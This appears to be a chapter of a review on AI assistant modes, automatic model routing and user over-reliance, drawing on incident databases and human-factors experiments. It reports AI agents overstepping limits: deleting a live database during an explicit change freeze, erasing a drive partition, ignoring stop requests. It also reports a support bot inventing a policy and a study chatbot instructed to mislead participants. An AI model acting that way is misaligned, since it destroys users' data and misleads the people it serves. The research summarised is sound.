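The broadest evidence comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*. They searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents for the names of 98 agent products, the tag "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they checked the remaining 950 candidates against the original news reports. They dropped 255 because no real agent was involved, nothing had gone wrong, or the failure hadn't arisen between the agent and the people around it.

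Two researchers then described what had broken down in 200 of the remaining 695 incidents, grouped the descriptions, and revised the groups over more than sixteen rounds. They ended up with 12 types of failure, and an incident can belong to several. The two agreed well when they separately coded the same 139 incidents. They also marked whether the user was involved in each of the agent's contributions (low autonomy) or the agent worked by itself between check-ins (high autonomy).

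Three of the 12 types bear on modes.

| Type | Meaning | Incidents | High autonomy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear role | People don't know that they are dealing with an AI, or in what capacity it acts | 88 | 25 | Cursor's support bot, signing as "Sam", told customers about a policy that didn't exist |
| Limited visibility | Users can't tell what the agent is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 | Claude Cowork was tidying a desktop when a folder with about 15 years of family photos disappeared |
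| Insufficient control | Users can't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 | Replit's coding agent deleted a company's live database during an explicit freeze on changes |

Mode confusion is not one of the 12. Limited visibility is the closest, because a user who can't see what an agent is doing can hardly work out its mode. Unclear role mostly covers other problems, such as chatbots that claimed to be licensed therapists. In the Replit case, the founder knew what state the agent was supposed to be in. The freeze was a mode set by a written instruction, and the agent broke it. Wang, Zhu and colleagues say an agent weighs such typed prohibitions against its other instructions.

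In another incident, ChatGPT addressed people by first names it had inferred from earlier conversations, even when they had turned memory off. The memory switch seems not to have matched the system's behaviour, though the source lists this incident under a different heading.

The counts include only failures that journalists and database editors recorded, so they don't measure how common each failure is. The researchers also checked 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all. All 23 fit the existing types.

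A bigger obstacle to counting mode errors is that neither database records how much autonomy the agent had or whether it was supposed to stop for approval. Without a record of which mode was active and which mode the user thought was active, nobody can tell a mode error from a case where the agent ignored its instructions.

### Can't the user just say what they meant?

Mode confusion is arguably less serious in assistants than in autopilots, because assistants can respond to corrections in ordinary language. A user who wanted action but got a plan can type "go ahead". One who asked in Chat but wanted the newer model can ask again in Work. Correcting the mistake takes a sentence and perhaps a minute.

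That seems right for most mode errors, including four of the six in the example above. It may also explain why so few such errors are documented, since people don't report mistakes that take ten seconds to fix.

But the user has to notice the mistake first. In *When Should Users Check?*, participants typically looked at the final screenshot and went back through the agent's steps only if it looked wrong. In five trials, they failed to identify the agent's error. In three of these, they could see that the result was wrong but couldn't find where the error had started. The agent had continued after its first mistake, and they had expected it to correct itself.

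Even when users notice a problem, their attempts to correct it can fail. Yue noticed within minutes and told the agent plainly, but it carried on. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 42 incidents in which an attempt to stop the system or hand over to a person failed. People who did regain control generally did so from outside the conversation. In one case, police had to enter a man's flat and unplug his Alexa, which was playing music at full volume at 2 am.

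Some actions cannot be corrected afterwards. A coding agent in Cursor deleted a company's live database and all its backups in about nine seconds. Google's Antigravity agent, asked to clear one project's cache, erased an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and most attempts to recover the files failed. Another agent, testing what it could do with a gym's booking system, removed a stranger from a waiting list and couldn't put them back. The stranger wasn't part of the conversation and couldn't object.

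Yue's inbox is a less certain example. Wang, Zhu and colleagues say the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but the screenshot Willison describes shows it moving emails to the trash, from which people can often restore them.

As far as the reports show, nobody caused these losses by choosing the wrong mode. The losses show how much damage the two serious mistakes in the example could do if the records had no backup. Instructions to the assistant are probably enough for a mode that only affects what it writes. For deletions, payments and messages to other people, the software itself needs to block the action until the user has answered.

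## Is it better for the assistant to choose its own settings?

Automatic choice is probably better for everyday questions, because few people change the settings, and a program that picks one for each request can do better than a single default. It may not be better when a mistake would be costly, or when the user knows something that the wording of the request doesn't reveal. Automatic choice spares the user a decision, but every automatic switch is an indirect mode change, the kind that surprised pilots. OpenAI tried automatic switching on hundreds of millions of people, and within about thirteen months had withdrawn most of it from ChatGPT's plans for individuals.

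### The ChatGPT model picker, 2025 to 2026

In the summer of 2025, a paying ChatGPT user could choose between GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and others. The names did little to help users tell the models apart. GPT-4o answered at once, while o4-mini, a reasoning model, worked through a problem before answering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the menu a "very confusing mess", according to Fortune (2025).

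On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced most of this menu with GPT-5, which its release notes called "a single auto-switching system". GPT-5 consisted of several models and a router, a program that sends each request to one of them and switches to deeper reasoning when it classifies a request as needing it. Paying users could still select GPT-5 Thinking by hand, but the older models disappeared.

The router failed for part of the first day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber", Altman said in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. Altman promised to show more clearly which model was answering and to make it easier to turn on thinking by hand.

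By then users were complaining on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* mentions broken workflows and the invisible model picker, as well as people who missed the old models. OpenAI had removed those models and introduced routing on the same day, so the backlash is a poor measure of what people thought of automatic choice. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast and Thinking modes*, some users also suspected that the router was sending costly requests to cheaper models to save OpenAI money.

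Five days after the launch, OpenAI added a choice between Auto, Fast and Thinking, and gave GPT-4o back to all paying users. A new optional setting restored o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and added GPT-5 Thinking mini. Plus subscribers who turned it on had eight options, although the product was meant to simplify the menu. BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* records the descriptions users saw, such as "Thinks quickly" for Thinking mini and "Thinks longer for better answers" for Thinking.

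In September, OpenAI gave paying users a control for how long GPT-5 Thinking worked on a question, because some had found it slow. The company also changed the default for Plus subscribers from Extended to the shorter Standard. Plus subscribers who didn't use the new control therefore got less thinking time than before.

The router could also override the user's choice of model. According to OpenAI's notes for 3 October, ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to GPT-5 Instant even if the user had selected a different non-reasoning model.

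On 11 December, OpenAI ended automatic switching to reasoning for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription, saying this was to "maximize choice". But The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. Reasoning also cost OpenAI more. If that's right, the router had done the opposite of what its critics suspected, at least for people who paid little or nothing.

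Even when users chose a level themselves, its thinking time could change while its label stayed the same. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately shortened the thinking time for Standard and Light, and accidentally shortened it for Extended too. It restored Extended's thinking time 25 days later, on 4 February.

In March, OpenAI reduced the main menu to Instant, Thinking and Pro, and moved automatic switching to a submenu. On 10 June, it replaced these with tiers: Instant, Medium and High, plus Extra High, Pro Standard and Pro Extended for Pro subscribers. This was mostly relabelling, since Medium was the old Thinking Standard and High was Thinking Extended. Users could still let Instant switch to Medium automatically until OpenAI removed that option for Plus and Pro on 14 September.

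At the end of October 2026, paying users set the level with a slider and free users had a Think button. According to OpenAI's help page, business customers could still turn on automatic thinking, and ChatGPT might still switch models for safety reasons or when someone reached a usage limit.

Some of the automatic choice now happens inside the models. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, did some extra reasoning on harder questions. A user who picks Instant therefore chooses a range of effort, and the model sets the exact amount.

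### How few people change a default

A few days after the launch of GPT-5, Altman published figures on how many people used reasoning models each day, which Willison (2025) quoted.

| | Before GPT-5 | After GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Less than 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

The Plus figures are more informative because these users paid $20 a month and had reasoning models in their menu, yet 93% of them didn't use one on a typical day. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) took Altman's figures as a sign that many people weren't getting the most out of AI.

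A daily figure exaggerates how little subscribers used reasoning, though. If everyone who used it did so on one day in seven, 7% a day would amount to about half of all subscribers each week. The router also can't have caused the whole increase, because people were trying out a new model in its first week and some of them will have selected Thinking themselves.

Defaults are powerful elsewhere too. *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001) studied an American company that began to enrol new employees in its retirement plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had to sign up. Many of those enrolled automatically also kept the default contribution and investment fund, a combination few employees had picked for themselves.

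So the rise to 24% shows that more people got reasoning, but not that they wanted it. Some apparently disliked the wait. As a made-up example, suppose 20 of a person's 100 questions need reasoning and a router judges 85% of each kind correctly. If the assistant always uses Instant, 20 answers will be too shallow. With the router, 3 will be too shallow, but 12 easy questions will take longer than necessary. The router is the better choice unless an unnecessary wait is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a shallow answer.

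But people notice a wait and may never notice a shallow answer, so complaints and daily usage will tend to make a router look worse than it is.

### What a router automates and what an agent automates

A system can be "more automated" in several ways. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) separates four functions that a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. In a hospital, one machine might flag abnormal symptoms, another combine them into a diagnosis, a third recommend a treatment, and a pump give the drug. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a doctor might choose the treatment after a fully automatic diagnosis.

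For decisions, the framework uses a ten-level scale. At level 1 the person gets no help. At level 4 the computer suggests one option, and at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves. At level 7 it acts and then tells the person, at level 8 it tells them only if they ask, and at level 10 it ignores them.

Here is how a router and two agent modes fit the four functions.

| Function | Router | Agent in plan mode | Agent that acts without asking |
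|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Reads the request | Reads the user's files | Reads the user's files |
| Analysing it | Estimates how hard the request is | Works out what needs changing | Works out what needs changing |
| Deciding | Picks a model | Proposes changes for the user to approve | Picks the changes |
| Acting | Passes the request to that model | Waits for approval | Makes the changes |

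The router automates all four functions, but only for picking a model. If it picks badly, the user gets a poor or slow answer. An agent can do far more damage at a lower level of automation, because its decisions concern the user's files. Designers therefore have to consider what the machine is deciding as well as how much is automated.

Two versions of the same router also fall at different levels on the scale. In August 2025, OpenAI let users see which model had answered by hovering over the Regenerate button. This didn't change how the router chose a model, but it brought the system to level 8 because users could now see the choice if they looked.

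### What happens when the automation fails

In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation in tasks such as air traffic control and process control. Many of the original papers didn't report effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation. A value of +1 means a measure always rose with more automation, −1 means it always fell, and 0 means there was no consistent pattern.

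| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped people while it worked but left them worse off when they suddenly had to take over. Human-factors researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls further. Workload fell with more automation in six experiments, didn't change in four and rose in two, a weaker result that narrowly missed statistical significance.

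The harm seemed to begin mainly when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that included this shift, the correlation was +0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. A plausible reason is that people who choose the actions themselves keep track of what is going on.

The −0.90 is less certain than it looks. The results for individual experiments suggest that only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them co-wrote the meta-analysis. The line makes sense, but designers shouldn't treat it as a precise threshold.

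Such results also may not apply to real workplaces, since most of the experiments used students. Jamieson and Skraaning consider the selection of the 18 studies reasonable, but they doubt that experimental data can predict how people will perform with any fairly complex system. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from their parts.

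For AI assistants, the meta-analysis applies more directly to agent modes than to routing. Even plan mode, which seems cautious, crosses the line into automated decision-making, because the agent selects the changes and the user only approves them. Someone who has spent a month approving plans may struggle to write one when the agent can't. A router picks the model but leaves the user's own task unchanged. Its failures also differ from those in the experiments, where people had to do the task by hand after a breakdown. If a router picks the wrong model, the user still gets an answer and doesn't have to take over.

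### Should the user or the system change the level?

*What to Automate* (Taylor, 2013) attributes losses of efficiency, performance and safety partly to designers setting the type and level of automation in advance. Either the system or the user can instead change the level during use.

In *Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey and colleagues (2006) had people do several tasks at once, including keeping a moving target centred. In one experiment, the system switched that task between automatic and manual control according to the person's brain activity. In another, people switched it themselves. Those who switched it themselves reported a higher workload, did worse at managing resources and were less aware of what their gauges showed. But other differences between the two experiments could have contributed to these results.

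User control looked better in *Adaptable and Adaptive Automation for Supervisory Control of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Kidwell and colleagues, 2012), in which people supervised several simulated vehicles. Their workload was again higher when they set the level of automation themselves, but they detected changes better and were more confident in their decisions.

Sauer, Kao and Wastell (2012), in *A Comparison of Adaptive and Adaptable Automation*, gave 36 people a simulated industrial process to run. Some set the level of automation themselves. For others, the system changed it in response to events or to how well the person was doing. No arrangement clearly led to better performance. People who set the level themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident. The system that responded to performance produced the most workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because people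 took each change as a sign that they were doing badly.

Choosing the level therefore takes effort in some cases, but it seems to keep people more involved. Neither approach consistently leads to better performance. Two of the systems in these experiments responded to the person's brain activity or performance, whereas a chat assistant's router responds to the request. The experiments provide some evidence about the effort of switching, but none about how well a router chooses.

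The best argument for a router is that many people can't choose a model well. The Decoder points out that even people who use the picker often can't tell which model suits which question. OpenAI can compare models on millions of requests, while a user sees one answer at a time and rarely sees the other model's answer.

Users, on the other hand, know things they don't type. In *ChatGPT just made it easier to pick the right model*, a TechRadar writer would choose Instant to ask how fast a jumbo jet flies and Thinking to ask how long memory prices will stay high. A router could probably sort those two questions, but no router could tell from them that the writer gets distracted by any wait of more than ten seconds. It also couldn't tell whether someone who asks if a contract clause is normal is a curious student or is about to sign the contract.

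The vendor's interests are another reason to leave the user some control. OpenAI pays for the reasoning and wants people to come back every day, so the best router for OpenAI differs slightly from the best one for the user, even if nobody intends to cheat users.

These arguments favour an automatic default that is easy to override. ChatGPT's phone apps have a good control for this. Since June 2026, paying users have been able to hold down the send button to choose a model for one message. Their default stays the same, so they don't have to remember to switch back. The foot pedal that reduced mode errors in a text editor had the same advantage.

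### What a label would and wouldn't fix

Much of the anger in August 2025 was about not knowing which model had answered. Labeling each answer with the model's name would fix that. On launch day, users would have seen hard questions going to the fast model, so they could have told a broken router from a bad model. They could then have selected Thinking and asked again.

A label that appears only when people hover over a button will mainly help those who are already suspicious. Even a prominent label may go unread, since most pilots in the descent experiment missed the letters that showed they were in the wrong mode. The label also appears after the wait, too late to save any time. If the assistant showed the chosen level and an estimated wait before it started, the user could still change the level.

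Users can't tell from a model's name whether it was the right choice. They would need to know roughly what another model would have done differently, and have a reason to think the difference mattered for this question. The label also has to keep the same meaning over time. In January 2026, the label "Extended" would have been accurate but would still have misled anyone who remembered what Extended did in December.

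## Why do people accept wrong answers from an assistant?

Users have to judge for themselves whether an answer is right, even when they know which model gave it, and they often accept answers they should have rejected. They may let the machine's advice replace their own judgment, be paying attention to something else, or think checking isn't worth the effort. The best controlled evidence comes from simulated flying, where an accurate gauge was always in view, but chatbot users usually have no such gauge. In one experiment, some chatbot users who became suspicious asked the chatbot itself and believed its reply.

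### Three explanations and their predictions

Researchers call these explanations automation bias, complacency and the cost-benefit account. They predict errors in different circumstances.

| Explanation | Why the error gets through | When people should accept more errors |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | The machine's advice replaces the person's own judgment | Whenever the machine gives advice, even with contrary evidence in plain view |
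| Complacency | The person's attention is elsewhere | When they have other tasks and the machine behaves steadily |
| Cost-benefit account | Checking seems to cost more than it would save | When checks are slow, errors seem rare or mistakes are cheap |

People accept wrong answers for overlapping reasons, and an error count alone can't distinguish between them. Someone who follows a wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge that contradicted it, may have looked without taking in the reading, or may have understood the reading and believed the machine anyway.

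### Wrong advice beside an accurate gauge

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also published in 1999. Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. The student had to press the right button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker on the map. Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but said the gauges and map were always right.

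There were 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Unannounced events missed, of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | No instructions given |
| Correct responses overall, of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

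Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, while nine followed every one.

The students with the aid still did better overall, gaining about 11 correct responses on the ordinary events and losing about 6 on the events the aid got wrong. At these rates, the aid would stop being worthwhile once it was wrong about roughly one event in five. This assumes all events matter equally, which they wouldn't in a real cockpit.

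The students underestimated the aid. On average they thought it announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they didn't follow it out of too high an opinion of it. But students who thought it gave wrong instructions more often tended to follow fewer of them, and those who felt they could leave responsibility to the aid followed more.

The results fit automation bias well, since a correct reading was on the same screen and the students knew they could trust that reading. They fit complacency less well. If the aid let students move their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have improved, but it didn't improve significantly. Students with the aid also found the experiment as difficult as the other group did and reported as much effort. The cost-benefit account remains possible, because the joystick task never paused and even a glance at a gauge took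 attention away from it. Students earning course credit also had little to lose from a mistake.

In a second experiment, 144 students worked with the aid alone or in pairs. The pairs missed about as many unannounced events and followed about as many wrong instructions as people working alone. The second person in each pair was supposed to help monitor, but also had 75 multiplication problems to do.

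### How other work crowds out checking

An experiment that varied people's other tasks gives better evidence for complacency. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people used a flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. In the main version, people tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some people, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others it alternated between high and low every ten minutes.

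After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were substantially worse at catching its failures than people with alternating automation. But when monitoring was their only task, people with either kind of automation caught failures very efficiently.

Workload can increase over-reliance because each additional task competes with checking for attention. Checking is also easy to skip because skipping it has no immediate consequence. This could happen to someone who reads a chatbot's summary during a phone call or supervises three agents at once. A control that takes effort to operate could also leave less attention for the answer. This last point is an inference, since none of the chatbot studies described below varied how busy people were.

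Reducing people's workload doesn't necessarily make them check more. In Skitka's study, an aid took over part of the monitoring, and students who used it missed events that people without it almost always caught.

The alternating automation probably kept people alert because it kept giving them reasons to check it. Steady automation gives them fewer reasons, and the most reliable automation gives the fewest. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that reliable automation therefore leaves people least prepared for its failures. Designers automate what they can and ask the operator to watch for trouble and take over when it comes. But the operator gets little practice at the task and has to stay alert while almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

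People who rely on an assistant often risk losing the skill they need to check its answers. A programmer who hasn't written a database query for a year may struggle to spot a bad one. The problem should get worse as models improve, because their remaining mistakes will be rarer and probably harder to see.

### When a check is worth making

On the cost-benefit account, people aren't necessarily careless when they skip a check. A check is worth making if

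p × d × L > c,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of checking.

Suppose a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors, and a wrong answer takes 30 minutes to fix. Checking then saves time only if more than about 8% of answers are wrong. If a wrong answer would take ten hours to fix, checking saves time even when only one answer in 200 is wrong.

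Real conversations provide weak support for this account. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) analysed 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message. The pairs came from two public collections of conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, running up to 2025. In about three-quarters of the pairs, the user was replying to something that could be checked. A language model sorted these replies into checking ("What is your source?"), challenging ("The notice says Monday") and accepting, which meant carrying on without visibly doing either.

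Users checked or challenged 28.7% of these answers. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, the tenth with the most checking had rates above 70%. About 14% of conversations that began with a request for technical help were in this group, compared with 5% of those that began with a writing task. Users may check technical answers more because it takes less effort, since bad code often produces an error message as soon as someone runs it and a weak paragraph doesn't. But assistants may also have made more mistakes on technical questions, or users may have cared more about those questions.

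The 28.7% figure may leave out some answers that users checked, because someone who looked up an answer elsewhere, found that it was right and moved on would count as accepting it. Biswas and Lin also didn't measure whether the answers were correct, so their figures are not over-reliance rates.

### What fluent text hides

The students in Skitka's study could check the aid's instructions against an independent gauge, but a chatbot's answer usually comes with no such check. The same system writes the claim, the reasons for it and the description of the evidence, and a false sentence can read as smoothly as a true one. Readers also may not know which sentence to doubt, whereas a pilot who suspects an instrument knows where to look next.

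An answer can also sound as if someone has already checked it. Biswas and Lin report that 31.9% of the answers appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. The true share is probably nearer 21%, because a small manual check suggested that about a third of those answers had been counted by mistake. The records may also omit some sources that users saw on screen. Even so, answers that mentioned an authority were hardly more likely than others to include a web address.

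Hedging by the assistant made little difference to what users did next. When an answer expressed uncertainty, users were about 10% more likely to check it, relative to accepting it. For challenging the answer, the difference was 4%. The wording of an answer was generally a poor predictor of whether the user would question it.

### Asking the chatbot whether it is right

In a laboratory study, researchers know which answers are wrong because they plant the errors. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 77 people a GPT-4 chatbot that had been instructed to mislead them. People ranked items by their usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarised a 700-word article about sneezing, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot had a wrong ranking for the survival items, 11 false details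 for the article and 20 for the trip. It was supposed to stand by these errors if anyone objected.

The researchers logged every click, scroll, copy and paste, then looked for patterns linked to how many of the errors people kept. In the trip task, people who relied heavily on the chatbot copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who relied on it less copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the result. In the two writing tasks, some people with low over-reliance began by reading the task page carefully. In the survival task, people with high over-reliance went back to the chatbot for each item, while others read its answer once and then made their own ranking.

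Nine people in the survival task paused, typed and retyped questions to the chatbot, and ended up relying on it heavily. Their questions included "But there is no air on the moon?" One participant described discussing a disagreement with the chatbot and wrote that "it convinced me".

These people were paying attention, and they checked the wrong answer by asking the assistant that gave it. Neither complacency nor a decision that checking was too much trouble explains this behaviour. It looks more like automation bias, though it's also how a reasonable person might respond to someone who seems to know more and has an answer to every objection.

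Participants also had only the chatbot and their own knowledge to rely on, because the survival task was supposed to be done without outside sources. This weakens Liu and colleagues' suggestion that participants failed to look for such sources. In everyday use, people could open a search engine, and some models would admit the mistake.

Other parts of the set-up also encouraged reliance. Participants had 15 minutes per task, the researchers made the tasks hard enough that participants would need the chatbot to finish, and the instructions told them to use it. The logged patterns are therefore better evidence of what over-reliance looks like than of how common it is. Frequent pasting may reflect haste rather than trust, and forcing people to paste less wouldn't necessarily make them check more.

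### Does skill or understanding help?

If people accept errors because they don't know how to use an assistant, experienced users should accept fewer of them. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, examined this in about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025. They used language models to rate how skilfully each user worked with the assistant, how complex the task was and whether anything went wrong. A failure was visible if the user showed some sign of it, for example by correcting the assistant, and invisible if the conversation seemed to go well but didn't give the user what they needed. The main results exclude two large groups of unusual conversations.

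| | Most fluent users | Least fluent users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Share of those failures that were purely invisible | 22% | 86% |
| All conversations with purely invisible failures | 14% | 21% |

The last row is the product of the other two, and the gap between the groups is much smaller there than in the row above. Some conversations had both visible and invisible failures. With these included, about 26% of the most fluent users' conversations contained an invisible failure, compared with about 21% for the least fluent. So although fluent users noticed many more failures, it isn't clear that they missed fewer.

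Fluent users also attempted harder tasks, averaging 3.1 on a five-point complexity scale, compared with 1.5 for the least fluent users. After controlling for task complexity and conversation length, Potts and Sudhof found that fluency was associated with more success. Fluent users' conversations were also more strongly associated with partial recovery, in which someone notices a failure and corrects part of it.

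Part of the link between fluency and visible failures comes from the definitions. The model that rated fluency scored users higher for refining and questioning the assistant's work and lower for passively accepting it. A user who objects to a wrong answer therefore looks more fluent and also makes the failure visible. The results support the modest claim that people who push back make more of their problems visible, so the assistant has a chance to fix them.

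Knowing how to use an assistant is different from knowing how it works. Pilots' gaps in understanding contributed to their mode errors, so it seems natural to explain to users how an assistant works. Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026), in *From Use to Oversight*, expected such an explanation to help. They asked 48 people with little knowledge of AI writing tools to write a cover letter with an assistant that offered up to five suggestions at a time. Two of every five suggestions contained a planted spelling or grammar mistake. Half of the participants first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it generated suggestions.

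The people who saw the longer video understood the assistant better and found it easier to use. But their letters contained more grammatical errors, and they tended to accept flawed suggestions more often. Rismani and colleagues think they may have trusted the assistant too much because they felt they understood it.

That's plausible, since knowing how a model predicts the next sentence doesn't help anyone predict which sentences will be wrong, but the evidence is weak. Only 42% of the people who saw the longer video were native English speakers, compared with 67% of the others. The researchers measured the letters' correctness with Grammarly, which also counts mistakes the writers made themselves. They say they considered the language imbalance in their analysis, but it's a serious problem in such a small study.

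Their pilot study, with eight people, had the opposite result. Among the suggestions people accepted, 11% were flawed in the group with the fuller explanation and 22% in the other. Someone choosing at random would have picked flawed suggestions about 40% of the time, so both pilot groups were evidently screening them. The main experiment gives good reason to doubt that explaining how the assistant works makes people more careful, but it doesn't show that doing so makes them less careful.

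### Were users right not to check?

None of these studies can show whether a user who skipped a check made a bad decision. In the laboratory studies, errors were much more common than they would be with a good assistant, and the stakes were low. For the conversation logs, nobody knows how much time or effort a check would have taken, or what happened after users accepted a wrong answer.

The over-reliance rate can't be used to answer the question either, because it can rise without leaving the user worse off. In the earlier example, a check takes 2 minutes and catches 80% of errors. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, the user should check them all, and will accept 2 wrong answers. If a better model gets only 2 in 100 wrong, checking no longer saves time, so the user stops and again accepts 2 wrong answers. The over-reliance rate has risen from 20% (2 of 10) to 100% (2 of 2), but the user has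 saved 200 minutes of checking.

This reasoning works only if users know roughly how often the assistant is wrong about the kind of question they're asking. Skitka's students misjudged their aid even after 100 events with an accurate gauge beside it. Chatbot users get much less feedback, and those who stop checking may not find out if the error rate goes back up. In the example, checking ten random answers in every hundred would take 20 minutes. If the error rate returned to 10%, a user would find at least one wrong answer in those ten checks 57% of the time.

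## Which interface changes reduce over-reliance, and at what cost?

Several interface changes make people accept fewer of an assistant's wrong answers, but most also seem to make them reject more right ones, so the number of correct decisions often stays about the same. The best-supported changes are making people think before they see the advice and giving them evidence they can check faster than they could do the task. Other changes lower people's trust in the assistant, or make them use less of its text, without any sign that people catch more of its mistakes.

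### Answering first, waiting or asking

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can go on, such as a checklist in medicine or aviation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such steps on AI advice, and later experiments often build on it. The researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in each meal with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and gave estimates of carbohydrate and flavour to support its suggestion. The researchers made it pick the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

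Some people saw the advice at once. Others had to do one of three things to see it: give their own answer first (which they could then revise), wait 30 seconds, or click a button. Results for these three designs didn't differ significantly, so the table combines them.

| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
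| Correct, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong advice | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall, accuracy barely improved. Judging from the averages, correct choices fell from roughly 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which would cancel most of the gain. That estimate comes from rounded figures, so the true drop could be smaller or larger.

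The drawbacks for users are less clear than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most. People found the forcing designs more complex, but they didn't find the task harder, and the average difference in liking (3.62 against 3.78 out of 5) could have been chance. The evidence of dislike is mainly a correlation: people who were better at resisting wrong advice tended to like and trust the system less.

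Buçinca and colleagues also compared people by "need for cognition", meaning how much someone enjoys hard thinking. With the forcing designs, over-reliance fell from 77% to 57% among those who enjoy it and from 50% to 37% among the rest, though the second drop wasn't statistically significant. But when the AI was wrong, both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). Those who enjoy hard thinking gained more only when the measure also included choosing the best replacement. They were also the only group that clearly liked the forcing designs less.

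Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a researcher who expects doctors and judges to tolerate such friction, but consumers to abandon products that demand mental effort. That seems likely, but these experiments don't test the prediction because participants were paid to stay.

### Forcing people to examine a plan

Results with language models are less clear. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues gave 214 people five writing tasks for which GPT-4o had already produced a plan and a draft. Three of the five plans contained a planted error, such as an illogical step. One group answered short questions about the plan's assumptions. A second group chose the plan's most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed. A third group did both, and a control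 group did neither.

Over-reliance was lowest in the group given questions about assumptions and highest in the group given the what-if exercise. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group, which did no exercise. Only the comparison with the what-if exercise therefore supports the abstract's claim that the questions reduced over-reliance "most effectively". Under-reliance and overall workload didn't differ significantly between any of the groups.

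A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, found the opposite result. People who answered the questions about assumptions had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work correctly. But in this analysis people also did better on the plans with errors, while in the unadjusted figures they did worse. The codes for right and wrong may have been reversed in the analysis, in which case its results would favour the questions. Until someone rechecks the data, the experiment can't show whether the questions help.

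### A disclaimer, highlighted words and a missing answer

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer two logic questions from the US law school admission test and estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. People answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. The researchers arranged for the advice to be bad about half the time. A control group saw ordinary advice, and the others saw one of three versions:

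- The disclaimer version ended with a sentence that began "Remember to verify this information".
- The highlighted version marked words to which the model had given a low probability, in pink below about 61% and in red below about 37%.
- The implied version gave the reasoning but left people to work out the answer.

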